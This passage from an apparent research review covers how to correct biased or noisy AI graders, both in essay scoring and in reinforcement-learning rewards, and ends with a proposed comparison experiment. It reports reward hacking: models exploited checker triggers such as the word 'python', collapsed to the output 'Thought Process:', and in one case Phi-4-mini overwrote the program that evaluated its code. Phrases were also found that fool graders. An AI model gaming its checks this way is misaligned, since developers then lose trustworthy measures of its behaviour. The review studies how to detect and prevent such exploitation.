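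In this model, random errors slow training but don't lower the accuracy it eventually reaches. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that such errors do lower it when training also penalises the model being trained for moving away from its starting point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that the two results need not conflict, because the first assumes no such penalty.

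El Mansouri and colleagues also designed a correction for noisy rewards. They estimated two reward models' error rates from about 1,494 school maths problems with known answers, after deliberately making half of the answers wrong. They then corrected the rewards in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A small Llama model's accuracy on one maths test rose from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model. The gains were 2.3 to 4.5 points in the other three maths tests, and 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems.

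This correction can't change which answers the grader rewards. It uses the same two error rates for every question, so after the program subtracts the group average, the corrected result is just the original divided by J. For the reward model behind the largest gain, J was 0.59, so the correction multiplied every result by 1.7. A developer could multiply by 1.7 directly and get the same update without estimating any error rates, which in effect weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

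Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the model didn't exploit it. With an AI grader that favoured certain opening phrases, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

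An offset or a fitted line can't correct this, so the developer has to change the grader, add other checks or stop training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a grader on phrases known to fool it. The average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses that such errors had caused. But a new search found phrases that fooled the fine-tuned grader 9% to 31% of the time.

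The review also describes an experiment that used the same direction in a model's activations in two ways. The activations belonged to the model in training, Phi-4-mini, not to a grader. Phi-4-mini had learned to cheat by overwriting the program that evaluated its code. Suppressing the direction linked to cheating while the model wrote its answers lowered the cheating rate from 99.9% to 72.3%. Only reading the direction, and reducing the reward for answers that scored high on it, lowered the rate to 24.9%. The experiment covered one model and one kind of cheating, but it supports trying a probe before steering. None of the ten families of remedies in the review includes steering the grader itself.

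Anchors also go out of date during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, conducted outside training, in which one grader's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger. Developers therefore need trusted labels for answers from the current version of the model.

### The best case for intervention

An accurate average doesn't help when each individual decision has to be right. For example, one biased mark can make a student fail, and a grader may have to decide within a second whether an AI agent's next action is safe. In the second case, there may be no time to ask a person.

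Steering could recover differences in quality that are missing from the grader's scores, which a regression can't do even if it uses a probe. Suppose two essays deserve 9 and 5 out of 10, but each comes with a note saying that other readers disliked it, and the grader gives both a 4. A probe can detect the note, and the regression can add 3 marks to each essay, but both then get a 7. If the model's earlier layers still represent the difference in quality, steering might remove the note's effect and produce scores of 9 and 5.

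The evidence so far shows only part of this effect. Xu, Li and colleagues reversed about half of the change caused by misleading cues but did not fully restore the ranking. The vectors used by Barzdukas and colleagues also changed many correct decisions.

Changing the grader's activations is most promising when decisions must be made immediately, the cause of the leniency is known but hard to measure, and a suitable open-weight grader is available. Most exams don't require immediate decisions. A school has days or weeks to mark an essay, so it can send a teacher the borderline cases and those where a probe detects a possible bias.

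### Which repair to use

The table assumes that human marks are the standard and that the anchors come from the same kind of work as the new items.

| Kind of error | Use of the scores | Repair the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Single scores | Subtract the offset | Strong, from tests on real essays |
| Smooth compression | Single scores | Fit a line | Fairly strong, though the gain may be small |
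| Offset or smooth compression | Ranking | None | Mathematical proof |
| Any of the four kinds | Average of many items | PPI++ with random anchors | Strong, but the savings in labels may be small |
| Random noise | Single scores | Average several calls | Strong |
| Recorded feature | Single scores or ranking | Regression with the feature | Moderate, and it depends on the formula |
| Unrecorded feature | Single scores or ranking | Human marking, or a correction with embeddings or a probe | Strong for human marking, limited for the others |
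| Known cause that is hard to measure | Immediate decisions | A probe, or steering if it passes a separate test | Weak |
| Offset or uniform stretching | Rewards in GRPO | None | Mathematical proof |
| Error that a model can exploit | Rewards | Improve or replace the grader and keep checking it | Moderate, from a few training experiments |
| J or correlation near zero | Any | Another grader or human marks | Strong |

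### A direct comparison with the same labels

The missing experiment could use one open-weight grader and a large set of essays that two trained people marked independently. It should test three errors: the grader's natural leniency or severity, the effect of a false note about poor reviews, and the effect of a more confident tone. The note is easy to record as a feature, but the tone is hard to measure. Researchers would add the note and the confident tone each to a random half of the essays, so that neither is related to quality.

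Every method would get the same budget of 50, 100, 200 or 400 human marks:

1. An offset or a line.
2. A regression with recorded features, such as length and the presence of the note.
3. The same regression with a probe reading added.
4. Steering, followed by a line.
5. A random vector of the same length, followed by a line.
6. Human-marked examples in the prompt.

The budget has to cover every step, including training the probe, choosing the steering strength and fitting the final correction. If people check 50 pairs of texts to confirm they are equally good, steering should have 50 fewer marks for the other steps. The researchers should also steer the grader on every essay, as a school would have to in normal use.

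The experiment would test the methods on a separate set of 1,000 essays and measure the error in the average score, the typical error on one essay, the rank correlation and the share of essays wrongly passed or failed. If two methods disagreed on 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions, the difference between their error rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with 20 random draws of human marks at each budget would show how much of the difference depends on which essays people marked.

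Comparing steering with the regression that uses a probe would be most informative, since both use the activations. Steering would be the better fix if it led to fewer wrong decisions than the regression with the same number of human marks, did better than the random vector, and did not add grading errors on essays that have neither the note nor the confident tone.
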